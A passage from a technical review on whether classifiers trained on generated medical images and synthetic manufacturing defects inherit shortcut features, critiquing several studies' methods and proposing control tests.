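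They then encoded labelled slices from other patients as sets of numbers and slightly perturbed those numbers to generate new slices, treating slices with and without a clot separately. To protect privacy, they rejected any set of numbers too close to that of a real slice. Since each new slice starts from the numbers for a real one, a catheter should appear about as often as in the real slices, provided that the numbers encode it. This kind of generator is therefore likely to copy a shortcut without greatly strengthening it.

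The researchers trained ten ResNet-50 classifiers on each kind of data, with 38,000 slices per training set, and tested them on 4,000 real slices. They repeated the experiment with RadFusion, a collection from Stanford, but kept the generator trained on RSNA. The mixed training sets contained equal shares of real and generated slices in both classes, so the source of a slice did not predict its label.

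| Collection | Training slices | AUC | Slices with a clot classified correctly | Slices without a clot classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | Real | 0.872 | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| RSNA | Generated | 0.862 | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| RSNA | Mixed | 0.865 | 92.0% | 69.2% |
| RadFusion | Real | 0.928 | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| RadFusion | Generated | 0.872 | 87.5% | 72.9% |
| RadFusion | Mixed | 0.916 | 89.1% | 78.6% |

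Training on generated slices lowered the AUC by only one point on RSNA but by nearly six points on RadFusion, where the share of clot-free slices wrongly flagged as containing clots rose from 17% to 27%. Thalhammer and colleagues suggest that a generator trained only on RSNA may be poor at reproducing features specific to RadFusion, but they also mention differences in patients, scanning and annotation.

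Neither result shows whether the classifiers inherited a shortcut, because the test slices came from the same collections as the source slices. One possible shortcut is the slice's position in the chest. A clot is visible only at the levels where it blocks an artery, while clot-free slices can come from anywhere in the scan. A network could rule out many slices by recognizing the top of the lungs or the upper abdomen, without learning what a clot looks like. A generator would probably reproduce these large anatomical differences more reliably than a small clot.

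Another result suggests that the encoder also relied on something besides the clots. A linear classifier that used only the 512 numbers reached an AUC of 0.927 on RSNA, higher than any of the image classifiers. Yet signs of embolism sometimes deteriorated when the generator redrew a real slice from those numbers. The numbers may therefore separate the two classes partly by position or other anatomy. (The high AUC could also have a more ordinary cause. The researchers describe splitting these data by label but not by patient, so neighbouring slices from one patient may have ended up in both training and test sets.)

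Slices labelled "embolism" that show no clot can push a classifier towards shortcuts, as can pneumothorax images that show no collapsed lung. Thalhammer and colleagues recommend that radiologists review generated images before anyone shares them, which would catch some of these errors.

### What a heat map can prove

To check for shortcuts, Thalhammer and colleagues compared heat maps from the classifiers trained on real, generated and mixed slices. In the examples they examined, the maps generally highlighted areas with clots and looked similar for all three kinds of training. They call this preliminary evidence that the classifiers had learned clinically meaningful features rather than shortcuts.

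The study used Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps in a late layer of the network. Each map records where a feature appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to changes in it, then adds the weighted maps together. The result is coarse because, for an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 8 × 8 cells. If the image spans 35 cm, each cell is more than 4 cm wide. Such a map can show the region of an artery, but it can't distinguish a clot from the vessel around it.

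Even a perfectly sharp heat map would show only where the network found its evidence. Han and colleagues give the example of an organ whose density and shape could both affect a prediction. The map would highlight the organ in either case. A chest drain poses the same problem because it often ends in the space where the air has collected, so a highlighted lung edge could reflect the air or the tube. Some shortcuts, such as the level of a CT slice or a generator trace that covers the whole image, have no particular location.

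Heat maps may also reflect the image more than the network. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps barely changed after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps probably followed edges in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

The similarity between Thalhammer and colleagues' maps is especially weak evidence against inheritance, because one would expect similar maps whether both classifiers had learned the core feature or the same shortcut. If the classifier trained on real slices used a shortcut and the generator reproduced it, the classifier trained on generated slices would probably highlight the same areas.

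Heat maps are better at raising suspicion of a shortcut than at ruling one out. If the heat map for a pneumonia prediction highlights a metal marker in the corner of a radiograph, researchers have good reason to investigate. They can remove the marker and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Stronger guidance and exaggerated disease

Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, measured how guidance affects a downstream model, which the studies of guidance on digits and faces did not do. They trained a diffusion model on 72,053 CheXpert radiographs, with the patient's age, sex and race and 14 findings as labels. They then made three generated copies of the dataset with the same labels but guidance scales of 0, 4 and 7.5, where 0 means no guidance. Finally, they trained a classifier on each copy and tested it on held-out real images and on generated images made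 with the same guidance:

| Training images | AUC on real images | AUC on images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Generated, no guidance | 0.797 | 0.802 |
| Generated, guidance 4 | 0.741 | 0.967 |
| Generated, guidance 7.5 | 0.698 | 0.984 |

Guidance made the generated images much easier to classify but much less useful for training. The classifier trained on real images also classified them well, with an AUC of 0.92 on both guided sets. Khosravi and colleagues explain that guidance "overexpresses" the requested findings, so a classifier trained on the guided images does not learn the subtler signs in real radiographs.

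The problem was hard to detect from image quality. The FID rose only from 6.4 without guidance to 7.4 at a guidance scale of 4, although the AUC on real images had already fallen by almost six points. At a scale of 7.5, the FID was 13.9.

The result shows that guidance widened the domain gap, but not that it strengthened a shortcut. An exaggerated lung collapse is still the core feature, and a classifier that relies on an obvious collapse will miss a faint one whether or not a chest drain is present. Guidance can exaggerate both core features and shortcuts, and an AUC averaged over all the findings can't show which of them the classifier used.

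One of the 14 labels, "support devices", covers tubes, lines and pacemakers and applied to 62.5% of the training images. Each generated image had the same labels as a real one, so the correlation between devices and disease carried over. Guidance may have made the devices more conspicuous, though it did not change how often the researchers requested one. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, it could raise a device's availability while its predictivity stayed about the same. Comparing patients with and without devices at each guidance scale would test this.

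These results also cast doubt on one comparison in the CT study. Thalhammer and colleagues trained a second diffusion model directly on the class labels, and a classifier trained on its images reached an AUC of only 0.777 on RSNA. They chose a guidance scale of 5 by eye from a range of 2 to 8, where 1 means no guidance. Weaker guidance might have produced better training images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the poor result came from using class labels.

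For their main experiments, Khosravi and colleagues used no guidance and generated ten synthetic copies of the dataset. Adding all ten to the real images raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.804 on CheXpert and from 0.739 to 0.756 on radiographs from Emory University. Without real images, they needed two copies to match the performance of the real data on CheXpert and three to match it on the collections from other hospitals.

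They warn that even such gains can be misleading when the test images come from the generator's source. Adding generated CheXpert images to a different real training set raised the AUC by 0.070 on test images the generator had trained on, but by only 0.043 on images from other CheXpert patients. The generated images apparently contained information about the generator's training images. The guidance comparison has the same weakness, because the generator had also trained on the real images used to test the classifiers.

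Khosravi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data from another source. This helps with leaked information, but not with a shortcut that both sources share, such as the chest drain.

### When generated images made classifiers fairer

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, report results that seem to contradict the idea that generators make shortcuts worse. They trained diffusion models on 201,055 CheXpert radiographs, using only the diagnosis as a label, and then trained a classifier for five conditions on different mixtures of real and generated images. The classifier best balanced accuracy and fairness when it was trained only on generated images. It did particularly well on 17,723 radiographs from the NIH collection, which the researchers had used only for testing.

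Its average AUC on the NIH radiographs was 5.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same network trained on real images. Its AUC for an enlarged heart was 21.1% higher. The difference in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies a fall from about 0.07 to 0.04. The average AUC also rose on CheXpert, but by less. One would expect this pattern if the generated images had weakened a shortcut that worked at Stanford and failed elsewhere.

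This explanation can be tested because the two collections differ in how often conditions occur together. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with atelectasis (a partly collapsed or airless lung), consolidation or edema also had a pleural effusion. In the NIH collection, most pairs of conditions occurred together much less often. A classifier that used an effusion as a cue for atelectasis should therefore have done worse on the NIH images, and one that had stopped doing so should have improved there. But the generated images improved the detection of atelectasis only marginally. The large improvement was in detecting enlarged hearts, a condition that Ktena and colleagues do not name among those often accompanied by an effusion. Weaker reliance on effusions is thus unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

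The smaller gap between men and women is also only indirect evidence. Ktena and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each sex, so sex could not help the classifier rank patients within either group. A classifier could therefore use sex as a cue for disease and still have the same AUC for men and women. Detecting that shortcut requires comparing men and women with the same disease status, as Müller and Berens did indirectly by reversing the correlation between sex and disease.

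Ktena and colleagues claim that generated images reduce spurious correlations, but they base this on their skin-disease classifiers. Training with generated images, rather than ordinary image changes such as flips and rotations, reduced the distance between images from different populations in the classifier's internal features by 18.6%. The features also needed 5.4% fewer dimensions to capture 90% of their variation. The researchers infer that the classifier had discarded information about where an image came from.

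Neither measure can distinguish a core feature from a shortcut. RandAugment, which applies random changes to real images, brought the populations even closer together, but Ktena and colleagues suspect that it encouraged the classifier to learn spurious correlations. A reduction in dimensions is also ambiguous, because a classifier that relied only on chest drains would need just one dimension.

The accuracy results for skin disease are more impressive. In one test, the real training set contained at most 100 images from the less common sex. Ktena and colleagues generated equal numbers of images of men and women and trained the classifier on a mixture of 75% generated and 25% real images. Its sensitivity to high-risk conditions rose by a relative 27.3% on the original population and 63.5% on an Australian one. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian images, so that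 population was not entirely new to it. Controlling who appeared in the generated images probably helped too. In the radiology experiment, the researchers requested images only by diagnosis, so they did not correct any imbalance between men and women.

Ktena and colleagues also warn that a generator may fail to produce some combinations of disease and patient group, or may produce only a narrow range of them. Inequalities in medical care could carry over into the generated images without being obvious to anyone who inspects them.

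### Editing radiographs to find and correct shortcuts

Cooke and colleagues tested whether existing models rely on other diseases as shortcuts. Sicker patients often have several findings at once, so a model may learn, for instance, to use edema as evidence for a hernia. The researchers added one disease at a time to radiographs without abnormal findings, then compared the models' scores before and after. Their image editor, RoentMod, adds noise to a real radiograph and then uses a text prompt to guide the noise's removal. With a moderate amount of noise, most of the patient's anatomy stays in place.

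The two readers judged 93% of the 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight conditions, RoentMod added the condition in 89 to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because RoentMod added them less reliably. They used the remaining six to test four published models and expressed each score as a percentile of that model's scores for the whole collection.

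All four models responded to diseases other than the one they were scoring. The pneumonia and edema scores from ElixrB, a large model trained on radiographs, were especially affected, with median changes of 58 to 75 percentile points. Another large model, Ark+, was affected least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

Some of this response may have been correct, because a model should report an enlarged heart if the editor has enlarged the heart, whatever the prompt requested. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the scores with how often their readers had seen each disease in the edited images. This accounts for visible additions but not for traces of the editing itself, since only the edited images had passed through the generator. Both large models tended to find edema whatever disease the researchers had added, possibly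 because slight blurring from the editor resembled fluid in the lungs. Running the originals through the editor without adding a disease would help measure this effect. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that invisible changes may have influenced the test.

They then generated healthy radiographs and edited them to make a training set of 136,000 generated images, which they combined with 65,315 real NIH radiographs to train their own classifier. Because the editor often added other diseases, they set the targets for those diseases by how often readers had seen them, rather than labelling them absent. For example, if the readers had seen an enlarged heart in 92% of the edema images, every edema image received a target of 0.92 for an enlarged heart. This avoids the worst labelling errors, but it assigns the same target to images with and without an enlarged heart.

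On NIH and Boston radiographs, the resulting classifier had an AUC 3 to 19% higher than that of a published model trained only on real NIH images. In external tests, it improved on that model by 1 to 11% for five of the six diseases. Models trained on much larger collections of real images still did better outside the NIH data. The published NIH model was not an exact control, because its developers had split the data differently. It may have trained on some of the test images, which would make the gain look smaller than it was. But the generator had trained on the Boston collection, so the Boston results may be affected by the leakage that Khosravi and colleagues describe.

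When Cooke and colleagues repeated the editing test, their classifier responded much less to unrelated diseases. This is encouraging, but the same editor had produced the classifier's training images. The classifier may have learned to ignore traces the editor leaves in images, which would improve its results on edited radiographs without making it less reliant on shortcuts in real ones.

The classifier had also learned a new shortcut. It scored one disease too low when another was present, apparently because the researchers had requested only one disease in each training image. It could make this error on a patient with both edema and a pleural effusion. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a correlation in generated radiographs affected a downstream model, although the researchers had introduced the correlation through their prompts and measured its effect on edited images. The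 researchers suggest including several diseases in the same image or recalibrating the classifier during training.

### The missing test on real patients

None of these five studies trained a classifier on generated images and then tested it on real patients grouped by both disease and a known shortcut. Han and colleagues did not train a classifier on their generated images. Cooke and colleagues broke the correlations between diseases, but they used edited radiographs. Ktena and colleagues used real patients from another hospital, where the correlations were weaker but still present. The echocardiogram experiment by Babu and colleagues broke a shortcut, but that shortcut was the difference between real and generated images rather than a medical cue that the generator had copied.

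The average results are mixed as well. Khosravi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Packhäuser and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on generated chest radiographs did worse than one trained on real ones. The CT study had a similar result, but Ktena and colleagues' radiology experiment did not. Khosravi and colleagues matched the performance of real data only when they generated two to three times as many images.

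Sensitivity figures for commercial products are hard to link to shortcuts inherited from synthetic images. Khosravi and colleagues cite an evaluation of four commercial tools for reading chest radiographs, in which sensitivity ranged from 63 to 90% for pneumothorax and from 62 to 95% for pleural effusion. Chest drains in the images could explain some of the variation for pneumothorax, but so could differences in patients, equipment or the size of the collapse. The ranges also don't show whether any developer trained a tool on synthetic images.

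Much of what a direct test needs already exists. Khosravi and colleagues have released their diffusion model and offer their classifiers on request, and Kina and Petersen have shown how to select CheXpert patients with and without drains. The test could measure how much accuracy the classifiers lose between aligned and conflicting patients, and compare that loss for classifiers trained on real images and on generated ones. It would use patients whom neither the classifiers nor the generator had seen. Repeating it with the classifiers trained on images generated at guidance scales of 4 and 7.5 would show whether stronger guidance increases reliance on the drain or only makes the disease harder to recognize in real patients.

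## What the evidence from manufacturing shows

Manufacturers can test for shortcuts more easily than hospitals can. An engineer can scratch a spare part, move a lamp or swap a camera, and see whether a defect detector still works. Few published studies do this. Most train a detector partly on synthetic defects and report its accuracy on real parts photographed under the same conditions.

Real defects are scarce on a good production line, so developers make synthetic ones. In *ISP-AD*, Krassnig and Gruber (2025) photographed a printed car part at a factory. Their images yielded 312,674 defect-free patches but only 711 with real defects.

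### Three ways to make a defect

Each way of making defect images could create its own shortcut:

| Method | Possible shortcut | Evidence that detectors use it |
|---|---|---|
| Render the part and its defect from a 3D model | Uniform lighting, or a surface that is too clean | None, only plausible |
| Paste or draw a defect onto a photograph of a clean part | The edge of the pasted area | Good for everyday objects, mixed for defects |
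| Have a diffusion model redraw part of a photograph | A smoothed or discoloured patch around the defect | None, though such patches do occur |

Rendered lighting predicts the label only if most defects are renders and most clean parts are photographs. Pasting and redrawing are riskier because a detector also learns from the areas of an image without defects. In an image made either way, every altered area contains a defect and every untouched area is clean, so signs of alteration predict the label perfectly.

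The evidence is strongest for pasted edges. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained detectors on images with everyday objects pasted into them. Detectors trained on directly pasted objects did poorly on real images, even though the edges looked subtle. Training on several copies of each scene that differed only in edge blending worked best, raising average precision by 8 points over no blending. The copies added no new objects or positions, so the detectors had probably been using the edges to find objects.

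It is less clear that this happens with defects. *Synth4Seg* (2024) reports that in early experiments on defect segmentation, Poisson blending, which smooths the pasted border, brought no noticeable improvement over direct pasting. *FLASH* (2026) notes that Poisson blending can also weaken small defects. One possible reason for the lack of improvement, then, is that blending removes some of the core feature along with the edge.

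*CutPaste* (2021) trained a model to recognize pasted patches. The model then detected pasted shapes it had never seen, such as hearts and digits, with an average AUC of 0.983. But those shapes also had pasted edges, so the model may have learned to recognize unusual content, pasting or both.

Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential PatchCore*, measured the effect of leaving water stains out of rendered training images. They rendered 80 aluminium plates twice with identical surface textures, once clean and once with water stains. On each set they trained an anomaly detector, which memorises normal surfaces and flags anything that looks different. On real plates, the detector trained on clean images wrongly flagged 52.5% of water stains, compared with 37.9% for the detector trained on stained images. The detector trained on stained images also flagged less of the real dents and scratches,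 probably because stains look somewhat like dents.

Mao and colleagues also added renders with the light source rotated or enlarged. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 36.8% to 40.8% for real defect pixels. Uniform lighting had therefore limited the detector, but it was not a shortcut, because the detector trained only on defect-free surfaces and there were no differing labels for it to associate with lighting.

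### SynSur

In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) generated defects with Flux.1-dev, a large text-to-image model. They first had a vision-language model describe real defects, and used the most frequent terms in its descriptions as the prompt. They then fine-tuned Flux.1-dev on 100 real defect patches with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

To make a new defect, they took the outline of a real one, resized it by up to 20% and moved it by up to 50 pixels. Flux.1-dev then redrew the area inside the outline in a photograph of a defect-free part. They kept the 420 of 1,000 candidates that scored best on similarity to real defects and agreement with the prompt. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlined each new defect, and they used this outline as the label. Finally, they blended the defect into the photograph by softening its edge.

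They tested the pipeline on BSData, which contains close-ups of ball screw drives (machine parts that turn rotation into linear motion) with small pits in the metal, and on scratched phone screens from a dataset called MSD. The detectors were YOLOv26 and YOLOX, which are convolutional networks, and LW-DETR, a transformer. The table gives average precision (AP) on real test images, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

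| Training images | YOLOv26, pits | LW-DETR, pits | YOLOX, pits | YOLOv26, scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.595 | 0.953 |
| 75% real, 25% synthetic | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.936 |
| 50% real, 50% synthetic | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.913 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 0.602 | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.872 |
| All synthetic | 0.393 | 0.456 | 0.294 | 0.500 |
| Full real set plus as many synthetic | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.908 |

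Synthetic images were a poor replacement for real ones. Adding them to the full real set slightly improved two of the detectors on pits but did not help LW-DETR, and it made YOLOv26 worse on scratches. YOLOv26 got its best result on pits, 0.667, with half as many passes through the enlarged set.

Inaccurate labels probably explain part of the loss. AP averages over several thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. At the loosest threshold, 50%, YOLOX's AP fell from 0.865 with real images to 0.730 with synthetic ones. At 75%, it fell from 0.685 to 0.148. YOLOX still found many of the pits but drew badly fitting boxes around them. A detector that relied only on signs of blending would have missed real pits at either threshold.

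SynSur may also have copied a shortcut. Most pits in BSData are in the upper left of the image, probably because of how the camera was set up. The images are at least 1,130 pixels wide, so moving an outline by 50 pixels leaves most synthetic pits there too. Kühn and colleagues wanted realistic positions, but a detector could learn to expect pits in that area. The real test photographs can't reveal this because they have the same bias, but shifting them so that pits appear elsewhere would reveal it.

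### How many real images can synthetic ones replace?

Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, plot the SynSur results against the share of real images in a training set of fixed size, from 0 to 100%. Two of them also worked on SynSur, and the data are the same, so this is not independent confirmation. Under the 50% overlap standard they use, accuracy on pits hardly rises once half the images are real. They conclude that synthetic images can replace about half of the labelled real ones while reducing accuracy by at most 0.02. The reduction was 0.020 for YOLOv26 and 0.012 for LW-DETR, but 0.024 for YOLOX.

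This comparison lacks a control, because neither paper reports a SynSur detector trained on only half of the real images. Such a detector might have done just as well, which would mean the synthetic images weren't needed to replace the other half.

Sinha and colleagues also describe ScratchSim, an earlier project that did include this control. It rendered scratches on 3D models of a matte industrial grip and a glossy toy Ferrari, with randomised surroundings. On the toy car, detectors trained only on real images failed once fewer than half of those images were available. Detectors that also trained on renders still did well with 10% of the real images, and with 50% they beat detectors trained on the full real set. The detectors must have learned something useful about real scratches from the renders. But training on renders alone gave clearly worse results than training on the full real set.

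### Scratches on a new product

In *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (Güğül, Levi and Acar, 2026), the team wanted to detect scratches on a grey metal product, B, but had no real defect images of it for training. They learned a representation of a scratch from four images of scratched parts of a white metal product, A, and used a diffusion model to draw 150 scratches on 20 photographs of clean B parts. The test set contained 133 real scratches on product B.

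| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scratches on A | 65.0% | 67.5% | 59.4% |
| Synthetic scratches on B | 77.7% | 93.8% | 54.9% |
| Real scratches on A, then synthetic scratches on B | 85.1% | 92.6% | 65.4% |

mAP is the mean of AP over defect types, here only scratches. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by just 1%, because a slight shift in a box around a thin scratch greatly reduces the overlap. The figures therefore show whether the detector found a scratch, not how well it outlined it.

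The rise from 65.0% to 85.1% came with far fewer false alarms. At the confidence threshold used for precision and recall, the percentages work out to 79 scratches found and 38 false alarms for the first detector, and 87 found and 7 false alarms for the last. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what an undamaged grey surface looks like. Güğül and colleagues retrained the first detector on clean B images alone and its performance collapsed, but training without any scratches teaches a detector to report nothing. Mixing the clean B images with real scratches on A would have been a fairer comparison.

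A second experiment started with four real scratches on product B. Training on copies of these four gave an mAP of 78.8%, and adding 150 synthetic scratches raised it to 83.3%. Recall rose from 50.4% to 64.3%, so here the synthetic images did help the detector find more scratches. The synthetic images also added 20 new backgrounds, which may account for some of the gain.

Güğül and colleagues matched the colours of each redrawn area to its surroundings, then applied Poisson blending. Without these steps, they saw seams at the edges and shifts in colour and lighting. They did not test whether a detector would use such marks as a shortcut, or whether fainter ones remained after blending.

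### Checking synthetic defects before training

Krassnig and Gruber drew their defects with a simple algorithm instead of a generative model. It traces a random path across a clean patch, gives the path a texture and changes the pixels along it. The algorithm rejects any defect that changes the patch too little to be visible, which prevents one kind of label noise. An expert also inspected up to 100 defects per set to adjust the settings.

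Krassnig and Gruber then compared 1,000 synthetic defects with real ones using FID. The synthetic defects were about as close to the real ones (54 to 57) as two groups of real defects were to each other (54). This is weak evidence of realism, because the groups contained only 52 and 46 real patches. The defects also cover very little of each patch, so the score mostly reflects the backgrounds. They recommend cropping closely around the defects in future comparisons.

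Under one type of lighting, a classifier trained only on synthetic defects missed 28 of 74 real ones. Of the 28 missed, 23 were defects spread over a larger area. This group includes marks left by the blade that spreads the ink, which the algorithm that drew the synthetic defects could not reproduce. Adding nine real defects from this group to the training data raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) from 0.70 to 0.91. Content missing from the synthetic images, rather than a shortcut, explains most of these errors.

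The same images may contain another kind of shortcut. When the researchers cut out real defects by hand, they left some patches with a narrow masked border that clean patches lack. A classifier could learn to treat the border as a sign of a defect and score better on the test set as a result. This is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since adding nine small, point-like defects raised the coefficient only to 0.76.

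In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) measured the realism of synthetic defects by comparing how synthetic and real defects change a network's features. They calculated the average change from clean to synthetic images and from clean to real defective ones, then took the angle between the two. An angle of 0° means the changes have the same direction, and 90° means they are unrelated. For reusable transport boxes, the angle was 73°, compared with 23° between two halves of the real defects. A classifier that scored images only along the synthetic direction would register 29% of the real change (the cosine of 73°).

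On the boxes, their classifier reached an AUC of only 0.70 after training on synthetic defects alone, and 0.88 when they added 10% of the real ones. On textures from MVTec AD, a standard benchmark, the angle was 42° and training on synthetic defects alone gave an AUC of 0.995. Good benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to performance in a factory. The low AUC on the boxes could reflect a shortcut, such as reliance on the texture used to fill the synthetic defects, but synthetic damage that looks unlike real damage would have the same effect.

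### What a gain on real parts can show

If training on synthetic defects improves detection on real parts, the detector must have learned defect features that carry over to real parts, or learned more about clean surfaces. Signs of pasting or redrawing can't produce the gain directly, because real parts don't have them. But a shortcut could still have carried over. For example, a detector can learn both what pits look like and where they usually appear, and it will score well as long as the camera doesn't move.

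Changing the part, the lighting or the camera can expose a shortcut copied from the original photographs. To find out whether a detector relies on marks left by the generator, developers can use clean parts that the same generator has processed:

1. Photograph clean parts that neither the generator nor the detector has trained on, and keep an untouched copy of each image.
2. Select an area in each image using the same outlines as for the synthetic defects, so that sizes and positions match.
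3. Have the generator redraw this area as clean surface, with the same number of steps, guidance scale, colour matching, blending and file compression as for the defects.
4. Ask an inspector to remove any image in which the generator has drawn a flaw.
5. Run the detector on both copies at the threshold used in production, and count the alarms in the selected area.

If the detector raises 10 alarms on 1,000 untouched images and 12 on the processed copies, it hardly responds to the processing. If it raises 300 on the copies, it has learned to treat signs of processing as a defect. As with other generator traces, the harm would come from what the detector failed to learn about real defects, so its recall on real defects measures that harm.

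One weakness is that a prompt for a clean surface may leave different artifacts in the image from a prompt for a scratch. Some of the images that *DefectFill* (2025) rejects could serve as controls without this problem, since they come from the same process and prompt as the images it keeps. Its diffusion model sometimes restores the clean surface when prompted for a defect, so the method generates eight versions of each image and keeps the one that looks least restored. For pasted defects, the equivalent control is a piece of clean surface from another part, pasted with the same blending.

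ISP-AD includes part of this control. Krassnig and Gruber drew defects on half of their clean patches and applied the same cropping, rotation and contrast changes to all the patches, so those changes don't predict the label. The drawing step still affects only the defective half.

*SurvAD* (2026) passes clean images and images with pasted anomalies through the same diffusion model, then trains part of its detector on both. This should discourage the detector from treating traces left by the diffusion model as defects, but it is a training method, not a test for shortcuts.

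Six searches of research preprints found no study that used processed clean parts as a control, and none that traced a failure in production to synthetic training data. The searches did not cover news reports or company documents, and manufacturers have little reason to publish such failures.
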